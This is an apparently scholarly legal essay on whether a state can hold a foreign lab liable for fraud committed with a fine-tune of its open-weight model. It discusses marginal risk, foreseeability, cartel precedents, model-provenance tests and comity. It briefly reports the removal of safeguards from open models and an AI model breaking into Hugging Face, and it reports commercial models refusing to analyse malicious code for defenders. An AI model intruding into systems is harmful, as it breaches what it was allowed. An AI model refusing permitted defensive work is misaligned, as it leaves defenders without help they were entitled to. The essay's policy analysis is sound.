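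The same model can do more damage in one country than in another. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers weigh a model's capabilities against the receiving society's resilience, including its cybersecurity and its citizens' ability to recognise manipulation. State E could cite its weak defences to show that the effect was substantial, and the lab would reply that State E could improve them.

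### Losses that would have happened anyway

The lab will also argue that the fraud would have happened without its model. Suppose the operator would otherwise have used another free model and caused three quarters of the loss in State E. Then €3 million would have been lost anyway, and the release accounts for the remaining €1 million. At the average loss of €2,000, that is equivalent to 500 victims instead of 2,000.

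Developers use the term "marginal risk", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The idea is appealing because a rule that stops one lab from publishing a model achieves little if criminals can use another that is just as useful, and many alternatives exist. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

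Closed models can also be substitutes for open-weight ones. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a subscription chatbot that its sellers advertised to criminals as having no filters, but that was reselling access to Grok, a closed model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The three-quarters figure in the invented case is therefore an assumption that a regulator would have to replace with evidence, for example by testing what the operator could have done with other models available at the time.

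However, every publisher can make the same argument. Suppose five labs have each published a model that would serve the operator equally well. If any one model were unavailable, the operator would use another, so each lab's marginal contribution is zero. Yet with none of the five, the operator could not have carried out the fraud in this way. If every regulator accepted this defence from every lab, no lab would be responsible for the €4 million.

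The same reasoning lets risk accumulate over time. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. A developer can also make an unacceptable increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended first setting a tolerable level of total risk, then comparing each increase with that level.

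The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparison with the world before modern AI from comparison with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently state which they mean. With the first baseline, the lab could subtract only what the operator would have stolen by writing the messages without AI. With the second, it subtracts €3 million, and would subtract more each time somebody published a better free model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six large AI companies referred to competitors' models in this way in their safety policies. The researchers doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

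Competition law offers a solution. Economists measure a cartel's overcharge by comparing its price with the price that lawful competition would have produced, without asking whether a different cartel would have formed. State E could likewise let the lab subtract only the harm that people would have done with models whose publishers had met the testing duty. The lab's share would then be €1 million if the other free models were tested, and the full €4 million if their publishers had also skipped the tests.

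That rule determines who is responsible, but the marginal figure is still the better guide to what State E would gain by acting. Even if a court counts every euro of loss against the lab, stopping this one release would have saved State E's residents only €1 million, and the regulator may have better uses for its staff.

Courts have sometimes refused to let defendants avoid liability by blaming one another. Ramakrishnan discusses the American litigation over DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that later injured their daughters. The daughters often could not discover which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In State E, by contrast, the regulator may know that the operator used a fine-tune of the lab's model and still face the objection that another model would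 have worked as well. The DES cases help more on the burden of proof. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often require less evidence of causation from a plaintiff who has strong evidence of negligence, so the doubt about the three quarters might count against a lab that ignored its testing duty.

### What a developer can foresee

Foreseeability is the easiest element for State E to prove. A court would ask what harm a reasonable developer would have expected, and developers have tested for much of that harm.

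Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, then trained it further for dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model was mostly less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better on biology than the best open models of the time. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

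A regulator can cite a study like Wallace and colleagues' to show that the developer knew how easily others could remove its safeguards. According to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed have appeared since the release. The developer can cite the same study to show that the release added little to what other models already offered. The centre objects that comparing a model with others already available makes the standard a "moving target", which each company sets without outside supervision. Wallace and colleagues did not test for fraud, so another lab could not use their result to prove that its own model gave scammers no additional help.

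A developer's published documents can also show what it expected. Z.AI published no safety framework when it released GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. It has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which warns that a few harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that one team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not do so themselves. The framework calls for developers to test, before publishing the weights, how their models perform after malicious fine-tuning. Z.AI would now find it hard to argue in court that it had not expected either risk. A court could also use the framework as evidence of what other developers should know.

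There is strong real-world evidence that people remove safeguards, but weaker evidence that harm follows. Stokel-Walker found thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, which proves that people strip safeguards routinely but not that those who download the models commit crimes. One developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into an "answering machine", while Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said that distributing such models to everyone creates obvious risks even if determined criminals could make their own. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found an uncensored service for sale on a hacking forum that could generate malware. As the Grok case shows, such an advertisement does not prove that the service uses an open-weight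 model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for regulating open releases but accepts that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models.

To establish foreseeability, the regulator has to show that the general kind of harm was predictable and that it could be expected to occur in State E. The lab need not have predicted this operator or these victims. The download figures are little help in showing where harm was likely to occur, but online fraud routinely crosses borders, and if the lab had advertised its model's command of State E's language, a court would have little difficulty finding that harm there was foreseeable.

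Fraudulent messages are among the first misuses anyone would think of for a model that writes, so the lab would have a poor defence if it claimed that it could not foresee them. It might argue, as Ramakrishnan does for developers in general, that a model with countless uses also has countless misuses, and that nobody can foresee or insure against them all. That argument is reasonable against a claim about a bizarre accident.

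Relying too heavily on developers' tests could discourage testing. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can deter companies from looking for risks, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. If State E treated a lab that had tested its model as better informed than one that had not, it would reward labs for not testing. The reasonable-developer standard avoids this in principle. A new law could go further and presume that a developer who skipped the usual tests foresaw what those tests would have revealed.

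### Whether publishing to everyone targets anyone

The 1982 Act's test does not require intention, but the American test for import trade still requires a foreign firm to have meant to affect the United States. The question of intention would arise if State E's law treated the downloads as imports. Tse and colleagues observe that an open release reaches every kind of user at once and cannot exclude some of them. The lab could argue that it therefore had no intention towards State E in particular. The regulator could reply that a lab which offers its weights to every country means people in every country to have them. That is true of the downloads, but it does not show that the lab meant anyone to suffer fraud.

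ElcomSoft, a Moscow company, sold a program that removed the copying restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. American prosecutors charged it under a copyright law that forbids selling such tools, and ElcomSoft argued that it had acted outside the United States. In 2002 a federal judge in California rejected that argument because ElcomSoft had offered the program from a server in the United States, Americans had bought and downloaded it there, and an American company had collected their payments. The judge treated this as conduct inside the country, so the prosecutors did not need to rely on its effects there. A jury later acquitted the company of the charges, which required proof that it had broken the law wilfully.

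The lab in State A has much weaker links with State E than ElcomSoft had with the United States. It sold nothing and collected no payments there, and it used a repository in State B. Only the downloads in State E resemble ElcomSoft's sales. If the lab sold a paid version or technical support to customers in State E, its case would be closer to ElcomSoft's, but the regulator would still have to connect those sales to the harm.

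The outcome in Dow Jones v. Gutnick did not depend on targeting. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones in Victoria, Australia, over an article in its magazine Barron's. Dow Jones argued that publication had taken place in New Jersey, where it had put the article on servers. Only about 1,700 of the website's 550,000 subscribers had paid with Australian credit cards. The High Court of Australia held that defamation ordinarily occurs where a reader downloads the material, because that is where it damages the person's reputation. According to the leading judgment, people who publish on the web know that their material is "available to all and sundry without any geographic restriction".

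State E's regulator would quote that sentence against the lab, and it supports foreseeability. But the rest of the reasoning fits the release badly, because Gutnick was injured when people in Victoria read the article, whereas the downloads in State E injured nobody. The operator's messages are a closer match, since victims read them in State E and lost their money there.

Dow Jones had argued that it would have to consider the defamation laws of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The judges thought this was exaggerated, because a publisher who writes about a named person can usually work out where that person has a reputation to lose. A lab cannot do the same, because it does not know who the victims of a later misuse will be. Gutnick had also limited his claim to the harm in Victoria. State E can similarly claim only for the harm on its own territory and exclude the other €46 million,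 but this would not narrow the effect of an order to change or withdraw the model.

### Whether a release should count at all

The best reason to treat a release as conduct with domestic effects is that publication is the last point at which anyone can control the whole chain of events. Afterwards, the affected state can only pursue operators one by one. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a defence of open release, concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one. If courts always held that strangers' choices break the chain of causation, developers could reduce their legal exposure by giving up control. Ramakrishnan identifies a related incentive. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if its weights are public than if a company hosted it and kept records, so the riskier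 kind of release can expose the company to less liability.

But a lab cannot comply with State E's law only in State E, whereas the vitamin cartel could have stopped overcharging Americans and carried on elsewhere. Blocking downloads from State E would not stop fraud committed from State D. To be sure of avoiding liability, the lab would have to follow State E's rule everywhere or publish nothing, even though 98% of its downloads come from other countries. Any other state with a similar loss could demand the same, and the strictest rule would apply to everyone.

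A rule that kept models off the market would also prevent uses that State E may value. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

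For ordinary fraud, the objection seems stronger than the argument for jurisdiction. The operator is an obvious defendant for State E, the release added perhaps €1 million to the loss, and a worldwide restriction is a heavy burden to impose to prevent that. The argument for jurisdiction is stronger if a model could help someone cause mass deaths. One release might then do irreversible harm in State E, and prosecuting the person responsible afterwards would do little to make up for it. A new law could cover foreign releases only where the foreseeable harm is that grave and the developer omitted tests that careful developers already perform. Such a law would not cover the lab's release, even if the lab had never tested its model for fraud.

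## Attributing harm from a fine-tune made in another country

The lab's weights reached victims in State E through a fine-tuner in State C, much as a component reaches a shop through a factory abroad. Competition courts have decided several cases about price-fixed components. The most useful ones concern a cartel of Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers that fixed the price of LCD panels, the flat screens in phones, laptops and monitors, from 2001 to 2006. Many of the panels went to factories outside America and Europe and then entered those markets inside finished goods.

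### Motorola's phones

The phone maker Motorola Mobility (not the Motorola company that sued Hytera) and its ten foreign subsidiaries bought panels from the cartel. In the Seventh Circuit's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation* (2015), Judge Richard Posner divided the panels by who bought them and where they went.

| Share of the panels | Route | Motorola's claim |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Motorola bought them for delivery in the United States | Sound, and not part of the appeal |
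| 42% | Foreign subsidiaries built them into phones and shipped the phones to Motorola in the United States | Failed |
| 57% | Foreign subsidiaries built them into phones and sold the phones abroad | Hopeless, because neither panels nor phones entered the country |

For the 42%, Posner assumed that the cartel had a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American commerce. The manufacturers knew that some of the phones would go to the United States, and he did not think that one assembly stage put "many layers" between the price-fixing and the American market. The claim failed because the last clause of the 1982 Act requires the domestic effect to give rise to the plaintiff's claim. The subsidiaries had paid the inflated price abroad, and any harm to Motorola was indirect, arising when it bought the finished phones.

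Motorola argued that it should count as the real buyer because it had set its subsidiaries' prices and quantities from the United States. Posner would not let it treat the subsidiaries as separate companies for tax purposes but as part of itself when it sought triple damages. The subsidiaries could sue in the countries where they were incorporated or where the cartel's members were located.

He also relied on *Illinois Brick* (1977), a Supreme Court decision that generally lets only a cartel's direct customers claim damages under federal law, because it is hard to work out how much of an overcharge each later buyer bears. He gave the example of a panel going up from $10 to $12 and the phone from $150 to $152. The phone's price would rise by 1.33%, and if competitors raised their prices too, Motorola might lose nothing. Motorola's own expert thought the company had raised its American prices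 by more than its costs had risen. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics* (2015).

The ruling restricted private claims but not public enforcement. On Posner's reading, the domestic effect establishes a violation of the law, and the "gives rise to" clause determines who may sue over it. The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court for little more than an assurance that it could still prosecute. Posner approvingly quoted a lawyer's argument that prosecutors consider how other governments will react, while private plaintiffs often do not.

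### The same cartel in a criminal court

By then a jury had convicted AU Optronics, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Motorola was suing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hui Hsiung* (2014, amended January 2015). Six manufacturers had met regularly in Taiwan to set target prices, and their sales staff used those targets in negotiations with Dell, Apple and HP. Two AU Optronics executives each received three years in prison, and the company was fined $500 million.

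The fine was based on the conspirators' combined gain, which the jury had found to be at least $500 million. American law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. AU Optronics argued that the court should count only the company's own gain and deduct what other members had already paid. The judges rejected the first argument because the offence was the whole conspiracy, so everyone's gain counted. They rejected the second because a criminal fine punishes an offender instead of compensating victims.

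The court also upheld the finding of a direct effect through finished goods, even under its strict definition of "direct" as an "immediate consequence" of the conduct. Panels made up 70–80% of the cost of a monitor and 30–40% of the cost of a notebook computer, so a rise in the panel price soon reached the buyer. Dell had a factory in Malaysia that produced only for the American market. By one estimate, $23.5 billion worth of price-fixed panels entered the United States inside other products. The government's expert admitted having no good data on the exact route from panel plant to American shop, but the court still upheld the conviction. The conviction did not depend on this finding, because the members had also sold over $600 million of panels directly into the United States, and the judges thought that evidence sufficient by itself.

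A newer case, the Ninth Circuit's *Seagate Tech. LLC v. NHK Spring Co. Ltd* (2026), shows how much can depend on where buyer and seller agree the price. NHK Spring, a Japanese manufacturer, had pleaded guilty to fixing the price of suspension assemblies, which hold the recording head over the disk in a hard drive. Seagate's subsidiaries in Thailand and Singapore bought the assemblies abroad, and about a third of the assemblies later entered the United States inside finished drives. The court refused to call those assemblies imports, reasoning that people describe a Samsung phone as a South Korean import wherever its battery comes from.

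But the court accepted that the subsidiaries might have a claim based on effects. A Seagate team in Minnesota negotiated the price every quarter, and the subsidiaries allegedly had to order at that price. If so, the inflated American price directly caused the overcharge in Thailand. It sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the evidence.

Motorola had made much the same argument about its own subsidiaries and lost. The Ninth Circuit said Motorola's case was different because it was decided on who had standing to sue, and because the Seventh Circuit had barely discussed the wording of the 1982 Act. NHK Spring (2026) disagrees and has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the two courts are in open conflict. The docket in *NHK Spring Co., Ltd., et al. v. Seagate Technology LLC, et al* (2026) shows that in October the justices invited the Solicitor General to give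 the federal government's view.

### Finished goods in European cases

The European Commission fined six Korean and Taiwanese panel manufacturers a total of €648.9 million in 2010 for operating a cartel. One of them, InnoLux, had built panels into finished goods outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and sold the goods to independent buyers inside it. The Commission counted those sales when it calculated InnoLux's fine. InnoLux objected that these sales were unrelated to a cartel in panels. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux* (2015) reports that the court rejected this objection, against its Advocate General's recommendation.

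According to Agence Europe's *Court upholds InnoLux fine* (2015), the rule counts only the value of the panel inside a finished product, so a €300 monitor with a €100 panel adds €100 to the calculation. Steptoe's *Fine or not so fine calculations* explains that the rule also covers only goods that the cartel member's own group has assembled. If InnoLux had sold its panels to an independent monitor factory in Asia, the rule would not have covered that factory's exports to Europe.

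Private buyers have fared better in England than Motorola did in Chicago. iiyama, a computer monitor seller, sued members of the LCD cartel and of an older cartel in cathode-ray tubes, the glass screens that LCD panels replaced. Its supply chain had bought the parts outside Europe. Latham & Watkins' *Cartelised products in or out of EEA* (2018) reports that one High Court judge held that the tube cartel had neither operated in the EU nor had qualified effects there. Another held that the LCD claim, as iiyama had first put it, fell outside EU law, but let iiyama rewrite it.

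In February 2018 the Court of Appeal allowed both claims to continue. According to JD Supra's *Lights Back On*, the court reasoned that nobody could rule out qualified effects before seeing how the cartels were meant to work and how they had actually worked, which the defendants' documents might reveal. On that view, according to Steptoe's *To infinity and beyond* (2018), an overcharge that a company's suppliers pay in Asia can count if it ends up in the price of goods sold in the EU. The court did not find that iiyama had suffered such a loss.

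Even a successful claimant faces the measurement problem that worried Posner. Solicitors Journal's *Granville Technology Group v LG Display* (2026) reports that, in another LCD claim, the Court of Appeal has replaced the trial judge's figures for both the overcharge and the share of it that the buyers had passed on.

### From panels to weights

The lab corresponds to the panel manufacturer, the fine-tuner to the phone factory, and the fraud in State E to the sale of phones in the United States. Posner's three shares of the panels also have rough counterparts. The 40,000 downloads in State E resemble the panels that Motorola bought directly, the €4 million loss resembles the panels that entered the United States inside phones, and the €46 million that victims lost elsewhere resembles the 57% of panels that never entered the United States.

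The comparison helps State E in some respects. Its victims lost their own money, at home, and nobody above them in a supply chain lost it first, so the reasons for rejecting Motorola's claim do not apply to them. The American cases are even more favorable if a public authority acts. The AU Optronics conviction shows that a factory in a third country does not by itself make an effect indirect, even under the strictest definition. If the lab asks a court in State E to dismiss the case at the outset, the regulator could cite iiyama and ask to see the lab's records of the release first.

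The analogy fails on the point that matters most for the lab, though, because the lab had no agreement with the fine-tuner or the operator and received none of the money. AU Optronics could be held responsible for other panel manufacturers' gains because the manufacturers had agreed with one another. InnoLux did its own assembly, whereas the fine-tuner has no connection to the lab and is more like the independent factory whose exports the European Commission could not count. The lab also did not know where its model would end up, while a manufacturer that sold panels for Dell's Malaysian factory almost certainly knew where they were going.

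The two cases also differ in what passes down the chain. The overcharge was already in the panel when it left the cartel's plant, and the phone factory passed it on, but the lab's weights contained no fraud. Wang and colleagues discuss a related rule in American product liability law, the component parts doctrine, which makes the supplier of a part liable if the part was itself defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. They point out that the doctrine assumes one can still tell the part from the product afterwards. Further training changes the weights themselves, so a court would have to establish what the fine-tuner altered and whether the alteration caused the harm, which makes a trial longer and more expensive.

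State E has one way around this difficulty. If the lab's offence is that it skipped a required test, the omission was complete before the fine-tuner saw the file, just as the overcharge was complete before the panel reached the factory. The regulator would have to show that the test would have changed something, for example that the lab would have trained the model differently or withheld the weights. It would also face the lab's argument about marginal risk, that the operator would have used another free model.

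Free weights also create a measurement problem. The InnoLux rule counts finished goods up to the value of the component, and the price of this component was zero. State E could instead use the lab's share of the work, which was more than 99.99% of the computing that went into the fine-tuned model. In AU Optronics, the panel's share of a monitor's cost mattered because it indicated how strongly a change in the panel price would affect the monitor's price. The lab's share of the computing does not measure how strongly a change in the lab's conduct would affect the amount of fraud.

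The component cases would fit much better if the lab had a commercial link with the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner were the lab's subsidiary, the two would form one group, as in InnoLux. If the lab had commissioned the fine-tune or taken a share of its earnings, State E could point to a contract and a payment, and the lab would find it harder to claim it had no connection to the fine-tuner.

### Operator, fine-tuner, lab

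| Target | Other people's decisions between its conduct and the loss | State E's best ground | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, State D | None | It deceived people in State E and took their money | Strong |
| Fine-tuner, State C | The operator's | Effects, if it built or advertised the model for fraud | Fair if it did, otherwise very weak |
| Lab, State A | The fine-tuner's and the operator's | Effects for the fraud, supply for its own duties as a developer | Weak for the fraud, fair for the duties |

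State E has by far its strongest claim against the operator, which chose its victims and caused their loss on State E's territory. The regulator hardly needs the effects doctrine for that claim.

The fine-tuner's place on the list depends on facts the regulator would have to find out. Someone who trains a model on thousands of scam messages and offers it on a criminal forum has done something close to helping the operator, and can expect victims wherever the buyers look for them. A fine-tuner who adapted the lab's model to answer customers' questions, and whose work the operator then misused, is in a better position than the lab. There is no sign that this person supplied anything to State E, while the lab served 40,000 downloads there. The EU's one-third rule would also exempt this person from a model provider's duties, since the modification is so small. An innocent fine-tuner therefore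 belongs at the bottom of the list.

State E should separate its two claims against the lab. The effects claim for the fraud is weak because the fraud depended on decisions by two people who were strangers to the lab. The supply claim does not depend on those decisions and has a considerably stronger basis for jurisdiction, but it requires a statute like the EU's and cannot be used to recover the €4 million.

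This ranking reflects only the strength of State E's legal claim. The lab is the easiest target to identify because it published its model under its own name, while the operator has every reason to hide. But the lab is also one of the hardest to hold responsible for the fraud.

### Proving that one model descends from another

State E can prosecute the operator without knowing which model it used. To pursue the lab over the fraud, State E must show that the fine-tune came from the lab's model and that the operator used that fine-tune on its residents.

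Hugging Face lets people who upload a derivative name its base model, and many do. Nobody guarantees that the entry is true, and a person who makes models for criminals may leave it blank. Other fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that has to run on top of the model it was trained with. If an adapter works on the lab's weights and produces gibberish on every other candidate, the model's origin is hard to dispute. A hash identifies only exact copies, so it can't trace a model whose weights have changed in further training.

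An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them number by number. Training starts from random values, so two separately trained models end up with very different weights even if they share a design, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this difference. The test identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. It still worked after long fine-tuning.

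That version of the test makes assumptions about how people trained the models, and it can fail when someone tries to hide a model's origin. For example, a person can reorder a model's units without changing its output, and a simple comparison of the weights then finds no resemblance. Zhu and colleagues propose another test, based on the models' internal activity, for such cases.

Often the regulator will not have the suspect model's weights, and can only send it prompts and read its replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares how often the suspect model and its supposed parent give the same output with how often unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of those the test labelled as derivatives were derivatives, and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives. The largest models tested had 4 billion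 parameters, and the lab's model, which took 3×10^25 operations to train, would probably be many times larger.

At those rates, a wide search would produce many false matches. Suppose the regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the lab's. A test that finds 85 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 produces 184 matches, and 99 of them are false. A match is much stronger evidence when the test is run on a single model that the police found on the operator's computer and other evidence points to the lab. A regulator should therefore use such a test to confirm a suspicion, and should report its false-match rate to the court with the result.

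A match also does not show which model came first. Two fine-tunes of the same original will resemble each other even if neither descends from the other, so the investigator has to test the other candidates and compare upload dates. A new model may behave like the lab's because its developer trained it on the lab's output, even though it contains none of the lab's weights. State E would then need different evidence that the lab's published file caused the harm.

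The last link, from the fine-tune to the fraud, is likely to be the hardest to prove. The tests require giving both models the same prompts, so messages saved by victims are a poor substitute for access to the fine-tuned model. In the AU Optronics case, the government did not need to trace the exact route of each panel because it had evidence of billions of dollars' worth of trade. State E, by contrast, is dealing with a single operator, and the files and logs that would identify the operator's model are on machines in State D or wherever the operator rents them.

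## Weighing the law and interests of the developer's home state

Even if State E has a statute that covers the lab and can prove a sufficient effect, State A may object that its own law allows developers to publish weights and that it wants them to do so. Courts treat such objections as questions of comity. In 1895 the U.S. Supreme Court described comity as something between an obligation and a courtesy, and judges have argued ever since about when it should change the outcome of a case.

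### Balancing two countries' interests

The best-known balancing test comes from a dispute about a sawmill. Timberlane, an Oregon partnership, wanted to mill lumber in Honduras and export it to the United States. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America*, a Honduran family's mill had closed and its assets had passed to creditors, including the mill's former workers, a local competitor and Bank of America. Timberlane bought the workers' interest. It alleged that the bank's staff in Honduras then conspired with the competitor to keep Timberlane out of the trade, using Honduran court orders that brought guards and troops to Timberlane's mill.

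The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 1976. Judge Herbert Choy thought the effects test incomplete because a court that applies it never considers what other countries want. He kept it as a first step, requiring some effect on American foreign commerce and one large enough to injure the plaintiff. The court then had to decide whether it should act, as a matter of comity and fairness, by weighing seven factors:

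- how far American law conflicts with the foreign state's law or policy
- the parties' nationality and main places of business
- how likely each state is to secure compliance
- how significant the effects in the United States are compared with those elsewhere
- whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce
- whether they could foresee that harm
- how much of the conduct took place in the United States and how much abroad.

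In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1983), the trial court again ruled for the bank, declining jurisdiction out of regard for the Honduran legal system. The Ninth Circuit agreed a year later, eleven years into the litigation. Timberlane's likely exports were tiny compared with total American lumber imports, and nearly all the conduct at issue had taken place in Honduras.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey of the federal appeals court in Washington criticised this weighing of interests in 1984, in a case about the collapse of the British airline Laker. He thought judges had no neutral way to compare one country's interest in competition with another's interest in protecting its firms. He believed they would favour their own country when in doubt, and that this partly explained why foreign interests so seldom won.

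### Hartford Fire and the "true conflict"

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of conspiring to change the standard liability policies that American businesses buy. Some defendants were London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. They had allegedly agreed not to reinsure policies on the old terms, such as those covering pollution. The British government told the Court that Parliament had set up a thorough system for regulating the London market and that the reinsurers had done nothing unlawful under it.

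Justice David Souter, writing for five justices, did not decide whether a court may ever decline a Sherman Act case out of comity. Even if it may, he saw no reason to decline this one, because British law did not require the London firms to do what American law forbade. They could obey both by not making the agreement. As Transnational Litigation Blog explains, this limits dismissal for comity to cases where foreign law requires the prohibited conduct, which lawyers call "true conflicts".

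Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four justices, thought the majority should have used comity to help decide what the statute meant, because judges should assume that Congress did not intend to regulate where doing so would be unreasonable under international law. He weighed factors much like Timberlane's. The reinsurers were British, had acted mainly in London, and worked in a market that Britain had chosen to regulate in its own way. Scalia would therefore have held that the Act did not cover them. He also argued that two countries' laws can conflict even if a firm could comply with both by following the stricter one.

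The majority's rule is easier to apply, since a judge only has to check whether the foreign law contains a command. But it gives no weight to a foreign state's decision to leave something lawful. Breyer came closer to Scalia's approach in Empagran in 2004, when he used comity to interpret the 1982 Act, though he refused to weigh interests case by case.

### Vitamin C and foreign compulsion

American buyers sued four Chinese exporters of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting supply. The exporters admitted that they had colluded but argued that the Chinese government had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed this in a brief, the first the Chinese government had ever filed in an American court. But China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports. In 2013 a jury found against the two defendants that had not settled,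 Hebei Welcome and its parent company. The judgment was about $147 million after the damages were trebled.

The Second Circuit threw out the judgment in 2016. According to *Comity or Compulsion*, it relied on the ministry's statement to find that the firms could not comply with both countries' laws. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2018, holding that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not accept it. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021), the Second Circuit examined Chinese law for itself and dismissed the case again.

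The vote was two to one. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) explains that the majority found a true conflict because Chinese law required the price-fixing, then weighed the remaining comity factors and dismissed the case. The Second Circuit thus uses the Hartford Fire rule to decide whether to weigh interests, and a list of factors like Timberlane's to weigh them. The firms did not have to show that China would have punished them for disobeying. Jones Day's *Second Circuit—Once Again—Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion-Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) reports that many trial courts had required this.

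*Divined Comity* (2023), a law journal article, calls the outcome a grave precedent for American victims of foreign firms. The criticism has force, because a government could protect its exporters by ordering them to form a cartel and then confirming the order in court. But a firm should not have to break the law at home to obey the law abroad, and governments can raise objections to such a policy with each other.

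A firm can also plead foreign compulsion if its own government left it no choice. This defence overlaps with comity, but it excuses the conduct, whereas comity leads a court not to apply its own law. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted the defence from oil companies that had refused to supply an American refiner because Venezuela's government had forbidden it. A government's permission or encouragement is not enough. In *Continental Ore* (1962), the Supreme Court allowed a claim against a company that Canada's government had appointed to buy vanadium in wartime, because there was no evidence that Canada had told it to shut out a competitor. The American agencies' 2017 guidelines recognise compulsion only where refusing would have brought severe penalties and the conduct took place wholly or mainly in the compelling state.

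European law has a similar limit. In Wood Pulp, the American exporters argued that Europe was interfering with the Webb-Pomerene Act, which exempts export associations from American antitrust law. The Court of Justice answered that the Act permits such associations but does not require them, so American and European law did not conflict.

### What a home state's permission is worth

Under this case law, the lab would lose. State A permits it to publish untested weights but does not require it to, so the lab can obey both states by testing first. A judge who follows Hartford Fire would therefore find no conflict, even if State A's government repeatedly praised open models in public.

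The developer's home state could create a true conflict by requiring publication, for instance of every model trained with public money, but few laws come close to this. Since 2024, Switzerland has required its federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop, but an exception for security would probably leave room for a foreign safety rule. Under China's proposed export licensing, a lab would need a licence to send a model abroad, so it could hardly argue that its government compels it to do so.

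Under Hartford Fire, a true conflict exists only when a party cannot comply with both states' laws. States seldom require anyone to publish a model, so one state's ban on publication will rarely conflict in this sense with the law of a state that allows it. The London reinsurers could have complied with American law by offering one set of terms for American policies and another for everyone else. The lab cannot comply in State E alone, so a ban there would also keep the model from people in State A, even though State A's legislature allows them to have it.

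But when State A permits publication, it also decides for everyone. State E cannot keep out a published model, or fraud that people elsewhere commit with it, so it is misleading to describe only State E's rule as reaching abroad. The two rules differ in whom they burden and in how easily somebody can correct a mistake. If State E is too strict, users everywhere do without a useful model until it relaxes its rule, whereas if State A is too lax, some people are harmed and nobody can recall the file.

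An Australian court faced a similar dispute over a video. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a service that a Sydney church was streaming online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X, the social media platform, to remove the footage. X blocked it for users in Australia, but the commissioner wanted it hidden worldwide because Australians could get around the block. Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order requiring this. He thought the law's requirement of reasonable steps did not go that far, since an Australian official would then be deciding what people in every other country could see. X's local block gave him an option between worldwide removal and no removal. State E has no such option against the lab, so its order is more intrusive, but it also has a greater need for one.

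The kind of order therefore matters more than whether a formal conflict exists. A duty to test whether the model is useful for fraud costs the lab some money and delays release by perhaps a few weeks, but people in State A still receive the model, whereas a ban takes it away from them. A judge who weighed State A's interests would have good reason to treat the two orders differently, while under Hartford Fire the result is the same for both.

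Timberlane's factors give the following picture for State E's claim against the lab.

| Factor | In the invented case | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with home-state law or policy | State A allows untested releases. A testing duty interferes a little, a ban a great deal. | Depends on the order |
| Nationality and place of business | The lab has its seat in State A and nothing in State E | State A |
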